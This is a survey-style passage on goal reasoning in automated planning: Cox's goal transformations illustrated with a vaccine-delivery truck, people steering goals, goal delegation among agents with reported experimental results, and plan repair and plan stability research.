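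Solving a modified problem completely differs from solving the original problem in part. If the truck carries on with its old plan after the breakdown, it fails by the classical definition, but it can drive the same route and succeed if it first changes its goal so that South's crates may arrive warm. The planner therefore needs no notion of partial success, because it can search for a plan for the easier goal like any other. However, "success" no longer indicates how much of the original request the truck fulfilled, so someone has to keep a record of that request.

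Cox restated the taxonomy in 2016, and the definitions of the operations here follow that wording. Deferral and abandonment come from other work on agents and are not separate operations in the 2016 list.

### Goals as positions in a space

Cox and Veloso described a transformation as movement through a space of possible goals. The statement deliveredCold(c₉, South) consists of a predicate and two arguments, a crate and a clinic. A transformation moves one of these parts along a structure that connects it to alternatives. The structure can be a hierarchy of broader and narrower kinds, an ordered list of values (such as frozen, chilled and room temperature), a number line, or a partonomy, which connects a whole to its parts (such as a town to its centre). *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2007) later described planning as a whole in this way, with the planner or its user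 moving goals through a "hyperspace" until the available resources and the demands of the environment balance.

The space contains only the connections that someone has put into it, so a planner can relax deliveredCold to delivered only if a programmer has recorded that deliveredCold is a kind of delivered.

The idea goes back to Ryszard Michalski's 1993 theory of learning, which treats problem solving as a series of changes to a body of knowledge. For example, a learner who has seen one blue truck may generalize that all trucks are blue. The analogy with goals is imperfect because generalizing a belief extends it to cases that may prove it false, while generalizing a goal makes it easier to satisfy.

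An agent transforms a goal mainly when its planner fails to solve the problem because it knows of too few resources, or when the agent notices a change in the world. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) studied how a planner can notice relevant changes while it is still planning. Their planner sets up monitors for the features of the world on which its decisions depend, as Vattam and colleagues explain in a survey collected in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013). When a monitor fires, the planner considers whether to respond, which can include modifying a goal. In the truck example, a monitor on the refrigeration unit would alert the planner at 9:45, while changes that don't affect the reasons for the plan would not interrupt it.

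### Broader and narrower goals

Generalization replaces the goal's predicate with a broader one from the hierarchy, usually because a resource is short. At 9:45 the truck can keep its crates cold for only 75 more minutes, but it needs 120 minutes to serve East and then South. The planner can replace deliveredCold with delivered for South's four crates. Each of those crates may now be warm or cold, so the number of goal states rises from 136 to 136 × 2⁴ = 2,176. The new goal is achievable because the truck can still finish at South by 11:45.

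Specialization is the inverse. It replaces the predicate with a narrower one, usually in response to a surplus. Suppose East turns out to have ice when the truck finishes unloading there at 10:45. Packing takes until 11:00, just before the cold runs out, and the truck can then finish at South at exactly noon. The planner can restore deliveredCold, which reduces the 2,176 goal states to the original 136.

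To do this sensibly, the agent has to store the original request for cold crates as well as the current goal. If it stored only the current goal, it could not distinguish a request it had relaxed from one that was never stricter, and it might spend 15 minutes packing ice around bandages that nobody had asked to keep cold.

Abstraction and concretion act on the objects named in a goal. Abstraction replaces an object with a broader class, so "c₉ is at South" becomes "c₉ is at some clinic". If the planner does this separately for each of South's four crates, each crate may go to any of three clinics, and there are 136 × 3⁴ = 11,016 goal states. The truck can satisfy the new goal by unloading all eight remaining crates at East, which takes 30 minutes and ends at 11:00. If the four crates must stay together, there are 136 × 3 = 408 goal states. The definition of abstraction doesn't specify which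 of these goals the planner should adopt, but the choice matters if a clinic needs all four crates to hold a vaccination session.

Concretion replaces a class with a narrower class or a single object. Suppose South's staff phone to say they will collect their crates from East. The planner can replace "some clinic" with East for those four crates, which reduces the number of goal states from 11,016 to 136. These differ from the original 136 because South's crates are now at East. The planner has moved up one step in the hierarchy and then down one, and its new goal is incompatible with the original.

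Concretion also resembles an ordinary planning decision, but it changes the goal. When the goal is "some clinic", a planner that picks East has only chosen a plan, and it can switch to North if the road to East closes. After concretion, East is part of the goal, so switching would require another transformation.

Other planning researchers use "abstraction" to mean a temporary simplification. Their planner leaves out details, finds a rough plan, and then fills in the details, so the finished plan must still satisfy the original goal. Abstracting a goal instead means accepting a less demanding one, and the change lasts until something reverses it.

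None of the named operations is specific to the partonomy, the hierarchy of parts and wholes. Moving up a hierarchy of kinds makes a goal easier, but the effect of moving up a partonomy depends on the predicate. A truck at the clinic's loading bay is also at the clinic, so changing the destination from the bay to the whole clinic enlarges the set of goal states. Securing a town, however, includes securing its centre, so changing the target from the centre to the whole town shrinks the set.

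### Moving a value along a scale

Erosion moves a value in the goal down an ordered scale, usually because resources are short. The truck's goal is easier to erode if it includes a number, as in "at least twelve of the twelve crates reach their own clinics cold by noon." This version still has 136 goal states. Lowering the required number to eight gives about 464 million, because any four crates may now be anywhere and in any condition.

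Four crates are already at North, so the truck needs to deliver four more and can take them to either East or South. Erosion leaves this choice to the planner, which gives it more ways to succeed but is a risk if the user cares which clinic gets no crates.

"Down" has to mean "less demanding" rather than "numerically lower". Moving a deadline from 12:00 to 13:00 relaxes the goal by raising the number, while reducing a required count from twelve to eight relaxes it by lowering the number. A programmer therefore has to specify the easier direction for each scale. The wording of the goal also matters. If "chilled" means "chilled or colder", relaxing a crate's goal from "frozen" to "chilled" enlarges the set of goal states. If it means "chilled but not frozen", the old and new goals have no states in common.

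Nor does erosion always help. As with the 13:00 deadline, it can relax a limit that isn't the one blocking the goal.

Escalation moves a value up the scale, typically when there are resources to spare. Before the breakdown, the truck was due to finish at 11:45, so the planner could have moved the deadline from noon to 11:45 without changing the plan. That would have shrunk the set of goal states from 136 to 128, but it would also have removed the truck's 15-minute reserve. Packing the ice at North would then no longer have saved the goal, because it delayed the last delivery until noon. An agent that escalates a goal whenever it has a surplus will have to erode goals more often later.

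### Substitution and the town centre

Cox defines substitution as replacing a goal with a logically or semantically equivalent one. His logical example is De Morgan's law, by which "p and q" means the same as "it is not the case that p is false or q is false". In the truck example, the goal that every crate arrive cold could become the goal that no crate be missing or warm. The 136 goal states stay the same, so this isn't a goal change by the test of comparing goal states.

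Rewriting a goal without changing its meaning can still be useful, because a planner such as Prodigy needs actions whose effects match the wording of the goal. If the loading and driving actions mention only crates that are cold and delivered, a planner given the goal "no crate is missing or warm" may find no action to start from. Rewriting the goal as "every crate is cold and delivered" lets the search succeed, even though the task was achievable all along. Semantic equivalence would cover goals that mean the same thing only because of facts about the domain, such as the fact that two names refer to one clinic.

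A recurring example of Cox's shows a different kind of replacement. An army has the goal of securing a town centre, but the fighting moves to an adjacent location. The army could still secure the centre, but doing so would now be of little use. Cox argues that a robust planner must alter the goal as little as possible to compensate. The natural change is to secure the adjacent location instead. The army could satisfy both goals by holding both places, but holding only one place satisfies only one goal, so neither goal's set of satisfying states includes the other's.

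The definition and the example can be reconciled in at least two ways. The change can be treated as abstraction followed by concretion, from the town centre to "some place in the area" and then to the adjacent location, so it needs no separate operation. Alternatively, goals can be considered equivalent if they serve the same purpose. If the army wanted the centre only to control the fighting, the adjacent location now serves that purpose. A planner can judge this only if it has a record of the purpose, as in Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals.

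The army could instead have written its goal as "secure the place where the fighting is". When the battle moved, this goal would have stayed the same and only the plan would have changed. So whether the example involves a goal change depends partly on the goal's original wording.

Paredes and Ruml (2017) extend this last point in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*. They argue that a planner that keeps planning during execution can handle scenarios that others had used to show the need for goal reasoning, and that several planners working together could handle more complex ones. In the town example, choosing the place would be part of a higher-level planner's plan, just as defending a port can be both a squadron's goal and a step in its commander's plan.

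This describes an army well, because an army has a chain of command, but it fits the truck less well. The clinics have asked for cold crates by noon, and no planner above the truck has a formula for the crates' ultimate purpose. Someone would have to write that formula before the choice between a warm delivery to South and a cold delivery to East could become a planning problem.

Robert Bobrow and colleagues use "substitution" in yet another sense in their contribution to *Goal Reasoning*. Their simulated driver is following a route through city streets when it hits a patch of ice while turning a corner. In one version, the driver loses traction and turns the wheel further, as it normally does to correct its course, and crashes into a building. In the other, it suspends the goal of following the route and puts its standing safety goals first. It steers in the direction of movement and brakes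 until it regains control. It misses the turn as a result, so it plans a new route and continues.

In the terms used for the other operations, the driver defers the goal of reaching an address and selects the goal of avoiding a crash. The two goals are in no sense equivalent, and the driver never gives up its destination. This small demonstration shows why an agent might need to set a goal aside even when a modified version of it is available, because no relaxed form of "turn left here" would have helped the driver stop the skid.

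Cox's requirement that the alteration be minimal is also hard to apply. *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) defines goal change as changing a goal to a similar one "such that the difference is minimal". One could measure the difference by counting steps through the hierarchies. Letting South's crates arrive warm takes only a generalization, whereas sending them to East takes an abstraction and a concretion. Warm delivery is the smaller change by that measure, but it is the worse one if the crates hold vaccine that heat destroys.

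Comparing goal states doesn't settle the matter either, because neither goal's set of states contains the other's. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle attribute this kind of difficulty to goals themselves, which they consider an insufficient basis for choosing actions. They define goals in terms of an agent's preferences and find that only some of the operations planners commonly perform on goals remain valid under this definition.

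### Adding, removing and keeping goals

Insertion adds a goal to those the planner must achieve. Unlike the other operations, it doesn't need an existing goal to work on. A new problem or opportunity triggers it. After the breakdown, for example, the truck's agent might add the goal that the refrigeration unit be working by noon so that the truck is ready for its afternoon round. If the planner must achieve both this goal and the deliveries, the set of goal states shrinks from 136 to 68, because the unit works in only half of the original states. Insertion never makes an unsolvable goal solvable.

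Cox notes that planners already perform a kind of insertion when they turn an action's unmet preconditions into subgoals. For instance, someone must load a crate before the truck can drive it to South, so Prodigy adds the subgoal that the crate be on the truck. If the planner added this subgoal to the final goal, no state would satisfy the combined goal, since a crate can't be on the truck and at South at once. The subgoal has to hold at some point during the plan and may be false at the end.

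The two uses of "insertion" are therefore different. Inserting a subgoal changes the planner's current task, but the same 136 states still count as final success. As with the bypass in Honduras, only the agent's reason for having a goal shows which kind it is. A working refrigeration unit is a subgoal if the agent wants it to keep these crates cold, and an end in itself if the agent wants it for the afternoon.

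Retraction removes a goal from the set the planner must currently achieve. If the truck's planner removes the four statements about South, each of the four crates for South may be in any of its ten conditions, and the number of goal states grows from 136 to 1,360,000. The truck can satisfy the remaining goal by stopping at East at 10:45. Retraction gives up more than allowing warm delivery does, but it is better if warm crates are useless, because it saves the truck a 45-minute drive.

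Cox counts some changes of plan as retractions too. A planner may find that the reason for a step has disappeared, as when a blocked road opens and the army no longer needs a bypass. It then removes the step and the subgoal it served. As with subgoaling, the user's goal states stay the same.

The identity transformation returns the goal unchanged. The catalogue includes it so that keeping a goal counts as a decision like any other. An agent that considered only the other transformations would relax its goal at every setback. When North has spare ice, the right response to the breakdown is to apply the identity transformation and repair the plan.

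### Retraction, deferral and abandonment

A planner that retracts South's deliveries stops working on them, but the definition of retraction does not specify whether the agent will ever return to them. Answering that requires looking at the agent's agenda, the full set of goals it holds, including those that are waiting.

Deferring a goal keeps it on the agenda for later, while abandoning it removes it for good. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a search and rescue system in which an agent that can't currently achieve a goal may defer it until conditions change or, in the worst case, drop it and form new ones. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives two reasons for abandonment that closely match the truck's situation: a permanent obstacle blocks the destination, or a delivery robot learns that nobody needs the package any more.

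In the truck example, whether the planner defers or abandons South's deliveries, it at first aims at the same 1,360,000 states, those in which North and East have their cold crates. If East turns out to have ice at 10:45, an agent that deferred the deliveries checks its agenda, finds that they are achievable again, packs the ice and arrives in time. An agent that abandoned them leaves the ice where it is, even though the four crates on board are still cold.

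Deferring a goal also takes work, since the agent must keep checking whether the goal has become achievable. Once the crates are warm, at 11:00, no change in conditions can make the original goal achievable, so keeping it on the agenda serves no purpose.

How an agent stores its goals can determine whether it defers or abandons an interrupted goal, without any deliberate choice. Vattam and colleagues describe agents that hold only one goal at a time, such as a robot soccer player that switches between attack and defence. Each new goal replaces the last, but forgetting the old one does little harm in soccer because the state of the field will soon require it again. Other agents keep their goals in a stack, achieving the newest first and then returning to the previous one, so they always defer an interrupted goal.

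Work on belief, desire and intention (BDI) agents makes finer distinctions. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) treats dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming a goal as separate operations. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, presents the first specification of aborting and suspending for all the common types of goal. Cox's list has no equivalent of resuming. The closest operation is insertion, but that creates a new goal, whereas resuming reactivates one the agent has kept.

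The table shows every operation applied to the truck. Each row starts from the original goal, except the rows for specialization and concretion, which start from a goal the planner has already relaxed.

| Operation | Change to the truck's goal | Trigger | Goal states | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | South's crates may arrive warm | cooling fails | 136 → 2,176 | enlarged |
| Specialization | South's crates must arrive cold again | East has ice | 2,176 → 136 | shrunk |
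| Abstraction | each of South's crates may go to any clinic | South is too far | 136 → 11,016 | enlarged |
| Concretion | South's crates must go to East | staff offer to collect them there | 11,016 → 136 | shrunk |
| Erosion | eight cold crates are enough | cooling fails | 136 → 464 million | enlarged |
| Escalation | deadline moves to 11:45 | time to spare | 136 → 128 | shrunk |
| Substitution, equivalent | no crate missing or warm | planner can't use the old wording | 136 → 136 | unchanged |
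| Substitution, not equivalent | East in place of South | South is too far | 136 → 136 | shifted, none shared |
| Insertion | refrigeration must also work by noon | cooling fails | 136 → 68 | shrunk |
| Retraction | nothing required for South | cooling fails | 136 → 1,360,000 | enlarged |
| Identity | none | North has ice | 136 → 136 | unchanged |
| Deferral | South waits on the agenda | South out of reach for now | 136 → 1,360,000 | enlarged for now |
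| Abandonment | South leaves the agenda | crates spoiled or no longer needed | 136 → 1,360,000 | enlarged for good |

### Overlaps and gaps

Several operations have the same kind of effect on the goal states, and which of them a planner has performed can depend on notation. For example, deliveredCold(c₉, South) could also be written as two statements, delivered(c₉, South) and cold(c₉). A planner that accepts a warm crate generalizes the goal in the first notation and retracts cold(c₉) in the second, but the goal states before and after are the same in both. The operations therefore classify edits to the description of a goal, and a programmer who chooses a different vocabulary for the domain also changes which edits are possible.

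In principle, an agent could do without most of the transformations on the list. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes a language called GOAL, whose agents have two actions for modifying their goals, adopt and drop. If an agent can adopt any expressible goal, it can get the same result as any transformation by dropping the old goal and adopting the new one.

The longer list helps the agent choose a new goal. An agent that has just dropped "all twelve crates cold" could adopt any goal, even an unrelated one, whereas generalization leads it directly to "eight cold, four warm". The connection between the old and new goals also lets the agent restore the original when ice becomes available. If it records only that it dropped one goal and adopted another, it loses that connection.

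The operations depend on each other. A planner can't apply concretion to South, which is already a single clinic, until abstraction has replaced it with a class. The broader operations on goals, such as selecting one to pursue or forming a new one, also interfere with one another. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2021) point out that these processes "are not independent" and study how an agent should choose when several are possible at once. Their 2022 paper gives the example of an agent that meets a serious obstacle and a new opportunity at the same time. The agent has to decide whether to change its current goal to get round the obstacle, form a new goal to exploit the opportunity, or do both, and in which order.

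The list isn't exhaustive either. Kondrakunta and colleagues' 2022 account of goal change includes shifts in priority, which change the order in which an agent pursues its goals but not the states of each goal. It also includes abandonment "in extreme cases", which fits badly with their own definition because an agent that abandons a goal has no new goal that could be similar to the old one.

The requirements of some goals can change without any operation. Vattam and colleagues note that Cox and Veloso also worked with universally quantified goals, in which some of the objects may be unknown at first. Suppose the truck's goal is that every crate labelled for South arrive there cold, and the driver finds a thirteenth crate behind the others. The wording of the goal stays the same, but the truck has more to deliver. The original state description can't represent the extra crate, so the planner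 has to extend its model of the world before it can compare the goal states.

The most serious gap is the lack of a rule for when to stop retracting statements from a goal. A retraction never makes the goal harder to achieve, and if the planner retracts all thirteen statements in the truck's goal, all 200 trillion states satisfy it and the best plan is to do nothing. Cox warned of this in 2016 and advised using goal transformations conservatively, but he left open how an agent should decide whether to change its plan or its goal.

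## 1998 to 2021: First tests, and goals changed by people or passed between agents

To test whether changing goals helps at all, Cox and Veloso added several of their transformations to Prodigy and ran it on air campaign planning. They could do this without a general rule for choosing between a new plan and a new goal.

The claim that this worked rests on the paper's abstract, where Cox and Veloso say their results "demonstrate the effectiveness of our approach" but give no figures. The general pattern is clearer in a 2016 test, in which Cox and a colleague set out to show the same trend with a different planner in a blocks world with limited mortar. Changing goals raised the score when there was too little mortar and made no difference when there was enough.

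Any other result would be surprising, and the size of the benefit depends on what the planner used for comparison does when it can't reach its goal. When the truck has no ice, relaxing the goal for South doubles the number of cold deliveries compared with a truck that stops because no plan exists, but gains nothing compared with a truck that ignores the breakdown and carries on with its old plan.

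A planner that learns of the shortage before it starts has no old plan to continue. If it accepts only complete solutions, it produces no plan and scores zero, so almost any achievable goal would score higher. A planner that kept the original goal and looked for the plan that satisfied most of it would be harder to beat.

### Letting people move the goals

An automatic planner also has to decide which concession is acceptable, and the goal alone doesn't contain that information. A person can instead change the goal and have the planner work out the consequences.

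Cox and Zhang (2005), in *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, took this approach with an interface called GTrans. The user places goals on a visual representation of the domain, assigns resources to them, and "steers" them along various dimensions until they fit. The software may still search for a plan, but the user doesn't need to know how. Most planning tools instead present planning as search, where the user picks an action that could achieve a goal and then deals with that action's preconditions.

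For the truck, a search interface might have the user choose whether to visit East or South first. The user would have to try both orders to learn that neither works. A goal interface could show that the two cold deliveries need 120 minutes of cooling and that only 75 remain. If the user relaxes South's goal to allow warm crates, the requirement falls to the 60 minutes it takes to reach East and unload there. The user can then see that the goals fit the remaining cooling time, and judge whether South would want warm crates at all.

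Cox and Zhang compared how people performed with each model of planning. In the abstract of their 2007 article, they reported that "many users do better" with goal manipulation. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants, describe their tasks, include any scores or identify which users benefited. Other users may have done equally well or better with search. These could include people who understand the planner well enough to direct its search, though this is a guess.

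The interpretation also depends on whether both interfaces let people change their goals. If only one group could relax its goals, that group would do better on impossible problems even with a poor display. The comparison would show that the display itself helps only if both groups had the same freedom to change their goals. Either result would be useful to a designer, but the first would support goal transformation in general, while the second would support a way of explaining it to people.

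### Passing a goal to another agent

When one agent can't achieve its goal, another may be able to. *A Distributed Planning Approach Using Multiagent Goal Transformations* (Cox, Elahi and Cleereman, 2003) defines a multiagent goal transformation as a directed alteration of goals by the agents in a group to adjust for missing resources or capabilities. Missing capabilities are a new reason for changing a goal. Unlike the truck, which had a plan until its refrigeration failed, an agent with the wrong capabilities never had one.

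In their system, each planning agent represents a domain with its own capabilities. The agents distribute tasks among themselves and join the resulting partial plans end to end, without a central coordinator. According to the abstract, this is preliminary research with examples from logistics, so it is evidence that the mechanism can run but not that it outperforms another.

Suppose an agent with only a truck must get a parcel from an office in one city to an office in another. It could change its own goal from "parcel at the far office" to "parcel at the local airport" and pass the rest of the job to an agent with a plane, which would leave the last stretch to a truck in the second city. The first agent's old and new goals share no states, because the parcel can't be in both places at once, but the group's goal is the same as before. Whether a goal has changed therefore depends on whose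 goal one compares, as with the squadron and its commander.

Cox's later lists of goal operations separate goal change from goal delegation, which means giving a goal to another agent. Both happen in this example. Pure delegation changes only who pursues the goal.

Suppose North has a spare refrigerated van when the truck breaks down. The van takes South's four crates from the truck by 10:00. The truck then reaches East at 10:45 and finishes unloading at 11:00, just as it can no longer keep crates cold. The van can also reach South at 10:45. All twelve crates arrive cold before noon, so the formula that defined success at 8:00 still applies and no clinic has had to concede anything.

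The truck's agent, however, has the same shorter list of deliveries as if it had retracted South's. The van's agent has gained a goal, as in an insertion. Delegating the goal therefore differs from dropping it in that another agent has taken it on. If the van refuses or breaks down and nobody notices, South's delivery has in effect been abandoned. For delegation to leave the goal unchanged, the goal also must not specify who achieves it. If South had asked for a particular driver, giving the crates to the van would be a goal change.

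In *Self-interested Planning Agents using Plan Repair*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt proposed an auction of goals and subgoals for agents that serve their own interests. Each agent uses its own heuristics or utility function to decide when to auction a goal and what to bid, and repairs its plan when it wins or sells a goal. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt report that the auction supported coordination in a logistics domain.

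### Choosing a receiver and telling it enough

In *Multi-agent Goal Delegation*, Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox (2021) worked out the steps of delegation for agents that are willing to help but have limited knowledge of one another. An agent delegates the goals it doesn't expect to have the resources for. It then has to choose another agent to receive them and decide what to tell that agent, which has to decide whether to accept.

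To choose a receiver, the agent identifies the goal's landmarks, which are states that every plan for the goal must pass through. It estimates how much effort each candidate would need to reach the first landmark and picks the one that would need the least. It bases these estimates on its own model of where the other agents are and what they can do. Gogineni and colleagues call this "theory of mind", the psychological term for inferring what others know and want.

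Next, the agent plans the receiver's route to that landmark and lists what should be true along the way. It searches its knowledge for facts that involve the same predicates or objects, leaves out those it thinks the receiver already has, and sends the rest. The receiver provisionally adds the new goal to its agenda, checks whether its resources still suffice, and rejects the goal if they don't.

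Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox (2022), in *Multi-agent Goal Delegation Using Theory of Mind*, illustrate the procedure with a simulated shipping route. Remus, an underwater vehicle, has to clear mines from two areas. On its way from the first to the second, it finds unexpected mines and forms a goal to clear them too. It doesn't have time for both remaining jobs. They have equal priority, so it keeps the new one, which is quicker, and looks for another agent to clear the second area.

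Grace, a glider surveying fish nearby, rejects the request because it can't clear mines. The rejection step matters because the selection step considers only the first landmark. If that landmark is being in the right place, a nearby vehicle without the right equipment can look like the best candidate. When Gogineni and colleagues suppose that Grace does carry the equipment, Remus picks Grace and sends it the positions of the mines Remus has found, so that Grace can avoid them on the way.

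### What the delegation tests measured

The 2021 experiment simulated part of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia, as a grid of 25 cells. One of three vehicles had to survey nine cells, and the other two eight each. Remoras, fish that attach to the hull, slowed the vehicles at random, and enough of them could stop a vehicle. In two of the cells, a strong current pushed any vehicle out of the region and disabled it, though the vehicle could still delegate its goals and call for help.

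Over 150 trials, teams that used the whole procedure achieved about 80% of their goals within 450 units of simulated time. Teams that delegated to a random vehicle achieved only 40%, even with more time. Teams in a world without remoras or currents achieved all their goals in 340 units. No vehicle could survey the two cells with the current, so teams that faced it could achieve at most 23 of the 25 goals, or 92%.

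The gap between 80% and 40% doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right receiver, because the teams that chose at random also shared no knowledge and had to accept every goal. Gogineni and colleagues attribute the poor result to a vehicle that, once disabled by the current, passed its goals to another vehicle without mentioning the current. The second vehicle was then exposed to the same danger. In the better teams, the receiver was warned and stayed away, so part of their advantage came from not attempting goals that nobody could achieve.

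The 2022 study tested the parts of the procedure separately. One of its two domains was a simplified Mars mission in which rovers collect samples and take photographs. Gogineni and colleagues used 100 problems with one to ten rovers, assigned the goals at random, and had random events damage the rovers' equipment. They ran every problem three times under each condition.

| How the rovers handled goals they couldn't achieve | Goals achieved |
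|---|---|
| No delegation | 63% |
| Delegation to a random rover | 67% |
| Auction to the lowest bidder | about 72% |
| Delegation to the rover with the lowest estimated cost | about 73% |
| The same, and the receiver may refuse | 79% |
| The same, and the sender shares what it knows | close to 90% |

Rovers in the first row could still select, form and change goals, so the table shows what delegation added to those operations. Delegating at random added four percentage points, and choosing the receiver by cost added another six. Letting rovers refuse goals added six more, because a refused goal went to the next-best candidate instead of staying with a rover that couldn't achieve it. Sharing knowledge added the most, about eleven points.

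The random assignment gave many rovers goals they had no tools for. This makes delegation look more valuable than it would be in a well-organised mission, where a competent dispatcher would avoid such assignments. On the other hand, some problems had only one rover, so delegation was impossible.

The auction is the most informative comparison because bidders report their own costs, so the seller doesn't need a model of them. It did almost as well as selection by estimated cost. In the underwater domain, where vehicles could communicate only when they surfaced every ten time units, an auction took at least twenty. It fell behind for a while, but given enough time it came close to the teams whose receivers could refuse. The model of other agents seems to have saved time more than it improved the choice of receiver.

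Gogineni and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is essential for managing goals in a group. Their results support a narrower claim, because the researchers didn't test an auction in which the seller also passes on what it knows. If communication takes few resources, a seller could send the winner everything it knows without needing a model of what the winner already knows.

Percentages of goals achieved also don't show when each goal was achieved. In the 2022 tests, a receiver finished its own goals before it turned to the delegated ones. This does little harm in a survey with time to spare, but if the van from North completed its own round first, South's crates could stay cold and still arrive after the noon deadline. The sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge the request and then returns to its own work. In the published procedures, the sender doesn't check later whether the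 goal was achieved, or take it back if it wasn't.

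## After 1998: Repairing the plan or changing the goal

Before an agent decides that it can't achieve a goal itself and delegates it, it can try to repair its plan. Most research on failed plans is about how to do this, usually with the goal kept fixed. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes a repair system that leaves out goal changes, partly because the researchers had no good measure of how large such a change is. They noted that most other repair work also deals only with disturbances in the world. Repair still matters for goal transformation because a planner that is good at repairing its plans has to change its goals less often.

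### Finding the broken step and closing the gap

A planner first has to work out which part of the plan an unexpected event has broken. Goldman and colleagues' system, SHOPFixer, records causal links as it builds a plan. A link is a triple ⟨e, p, t⟩, meaning that action e made p true and step t needs p. If an unexpected event makes p false, the planner looks up the links for p and finds the first remaining step that needs it. If there is no such step, the plan is still valid.

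A fault in the truck's radio would not affect any link, but the broken refrigeration unit does, because the plan relied on it to keep the crates cold on both remaining drives. The insulation is enough for the drive to East but not for the drive to South, so the plan first fails on the way to South. The repair has to happen at North, where the ice is, over an hour before any crate would become warm, so a planner that reconsidered only the failing step would miss it.

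In 2005, van der Krogt and de Weerdt explained in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* that repair combines removing actions from a plan with adding new ones. In their example, someone about to drive to a meeting finds that the car has a flat tyre. Changing the tyre only requires adding actions to the plan. If that would take too long, the person has to remove the drive and add a taxi ride.

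Trying every combination of actions to remove would take exponential time, so the method trims the plan from its edges. It considers removing actions that depend directly on the starting situation, and actions whose effects are goals or are not used later. An ordinary planning heuristic estimates how much work each trimmed plan would take to complete. The planner picks the most promising one and tries to complete it by adding actions. If no trimmed plan works, the planner removes more actions. If repair keeps failing, it eventually discards the whole plan and plans from scratch.

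### CPEF: repair in a running system

The Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF), from the research institute SRI International, combined planning, monitoring and repair for simulated air campaigns. Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, reports that the project began in April 1997 and was planned for three years, but the military programme it belonged to ended in December 1998.

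CPEF's plans contained several thousand nodes and could span more than 30 levels, from broad objectives down to single missions. Pilots and support staff would carry them out, so the software could only follow progress through reports, which might be late or missing. It therefore relied on monitors, rules that link an event to a response. A failure monitor responds to a problem that has already occurred, a knowledge monitor checks whether information needed for a decision has arrived, and an assumption monitor checks for changes that would later undermine the plan.

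CPEF generated assumption monitors automatically. It collected the conditions that each part of the plan relied on, leaving out those that couldn't change, such as geography, and those that an earlier action in the plan would bring about. It monitored the rest, such as troop locations and threat levels. When one of these conditions failed, CPEF could alert the user, repair the plan or start a standard procedure.

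Planning systems at the time generally recognized two kinds of failure: an action's preconditions don't hold, or the action doesn't have its intended effect. CPEF added two more. An aggregate failure occurs when too many actions in a group fail. Air planners often schedule more missions than they need, so one failed attack on a missile site may not matter, but failures above a set threshold trigger a repair. An unattributable failure occurs when every action has succeeded but someone still judges the plan inadequate. For example, a commander might declare that an attempt to breach the enemy's air defences had failed even though each mission had gone as planned. In such cases the formal goal differs from the commander's actual aim, and only a person can detect the difference.

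To repair a plan, CPEF found the node where the failure originated, removed everything below it and replanned that part. If this didn't work, it repeated the process from the parent node. It favoured small changes because redirecting crews is expensive.

One kind of repair came close to a goal change. A node in the plan could generate a defence task for every threatened site, so CPEF added a task when another site came under threat and removed a site's task when the threat to it passed. A squadron assigned to one of these sites would gain or lose a goal, but the campaign's goal of protecting all threatened sites stayed the same.

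The developers couldn't test CPEF in a real operation and had no suitable simulator, so they wrote one. It drew the outcome of each action from probabilities that the user set and didn't track the state of the simulated world. Their demonstrations showed that CPEF's parts worked together, but couldn't show whether repaired plans led to better campaigns.

### Repair in theory and in practice

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that reusing a plan is, in the worst case, no easier than making a new one. They asked whether, given a new problem, a plan for an old problem and a number k, there is a plan for the new problem that keeps at least k steps of the old plan. If the old plan is empty and k is zero, this is ordinary planning, so modifying plans can't be easier in general. Like planning, it is PSPACE-complete.

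Modifying a plan can even be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems that a planner can solve from scratch in polynomial time, but for which keeping as much of the old plan as possible is NP-complete. In their proof, the starting state contains a pair of facts for each of m variables, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". The old plan deletes all of these facts. The new goal needs at least one fact from each pair, and it also contains clauses that each need one of several facts. A planner working from scratch easily meets this goal by leaving out the deleting steps, which keeps every fact. A planner that may drop only m of the old steps can save just one fact from each pair, so it must choose values for the variables that make all the clauses true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

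This result holds even if the new goal differs from the old one in only one statement. The minimal goal changes that Cox recommends therefore don't guarantee that the planner can easily adapt its plan. Nebel and Koehler concluded that preserving as much of a plan as possible makes sense when changing the plan has drawbacks of its own, but not as a way to save computing time.

Worst cases may be rare in practice. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added their repair method to an existing planner, VHPOP, and ran it on more than 250 problems about moving balls, parcels and rocket passengers. Each problem changed the initial state or the goals of an earlier one. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases, usually because little of the plan was left to complete. In the exceptions, heuristics misled the planner. On one parcel problem, it backtracked 228 times during repair, compared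 with 45 times when planning from scratch.

The repaired plans were slightly longer. Suppose a robot's plan takes a ball from room A to room B, and the goal changes to room C. The easiest repair is to add three actions that carry the ball from B to C, although the robot could have taken it straight to C.

### Plan stability

A repaired plan also tends to resemble the old one, a property that Fox and colleagues call stability. They compared replanning with repair and measured the distance between the old plan π and the new plan π′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

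D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

In their experiments, repair produced more stable plans than replanning and could also be faster. However, all the disturbances occurred before the agent started to carry out the plan.

Goldman and colleagues extended the comparison to disturbances in the middle of a plan, using over 700 problems from three standard benchmarks. They also replaced the distance measure, which ignores the order of actions and counts switching to another truck as just as large a change as switching to a boat. Their new measure uses how well the two plans compress together, so plans that share patterns count as similar. Repair again produced more stable plans. It was also faster with their own planner, but with Fox and colleagues' planner it was clearly faster on only one benchmark. On the other two, both methods finished within a few hundredths of a second.

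These results can't show how repair compares with changing the goal, because Goldman and colleagues designed their disturbances so that a plan for the original goal always existed.

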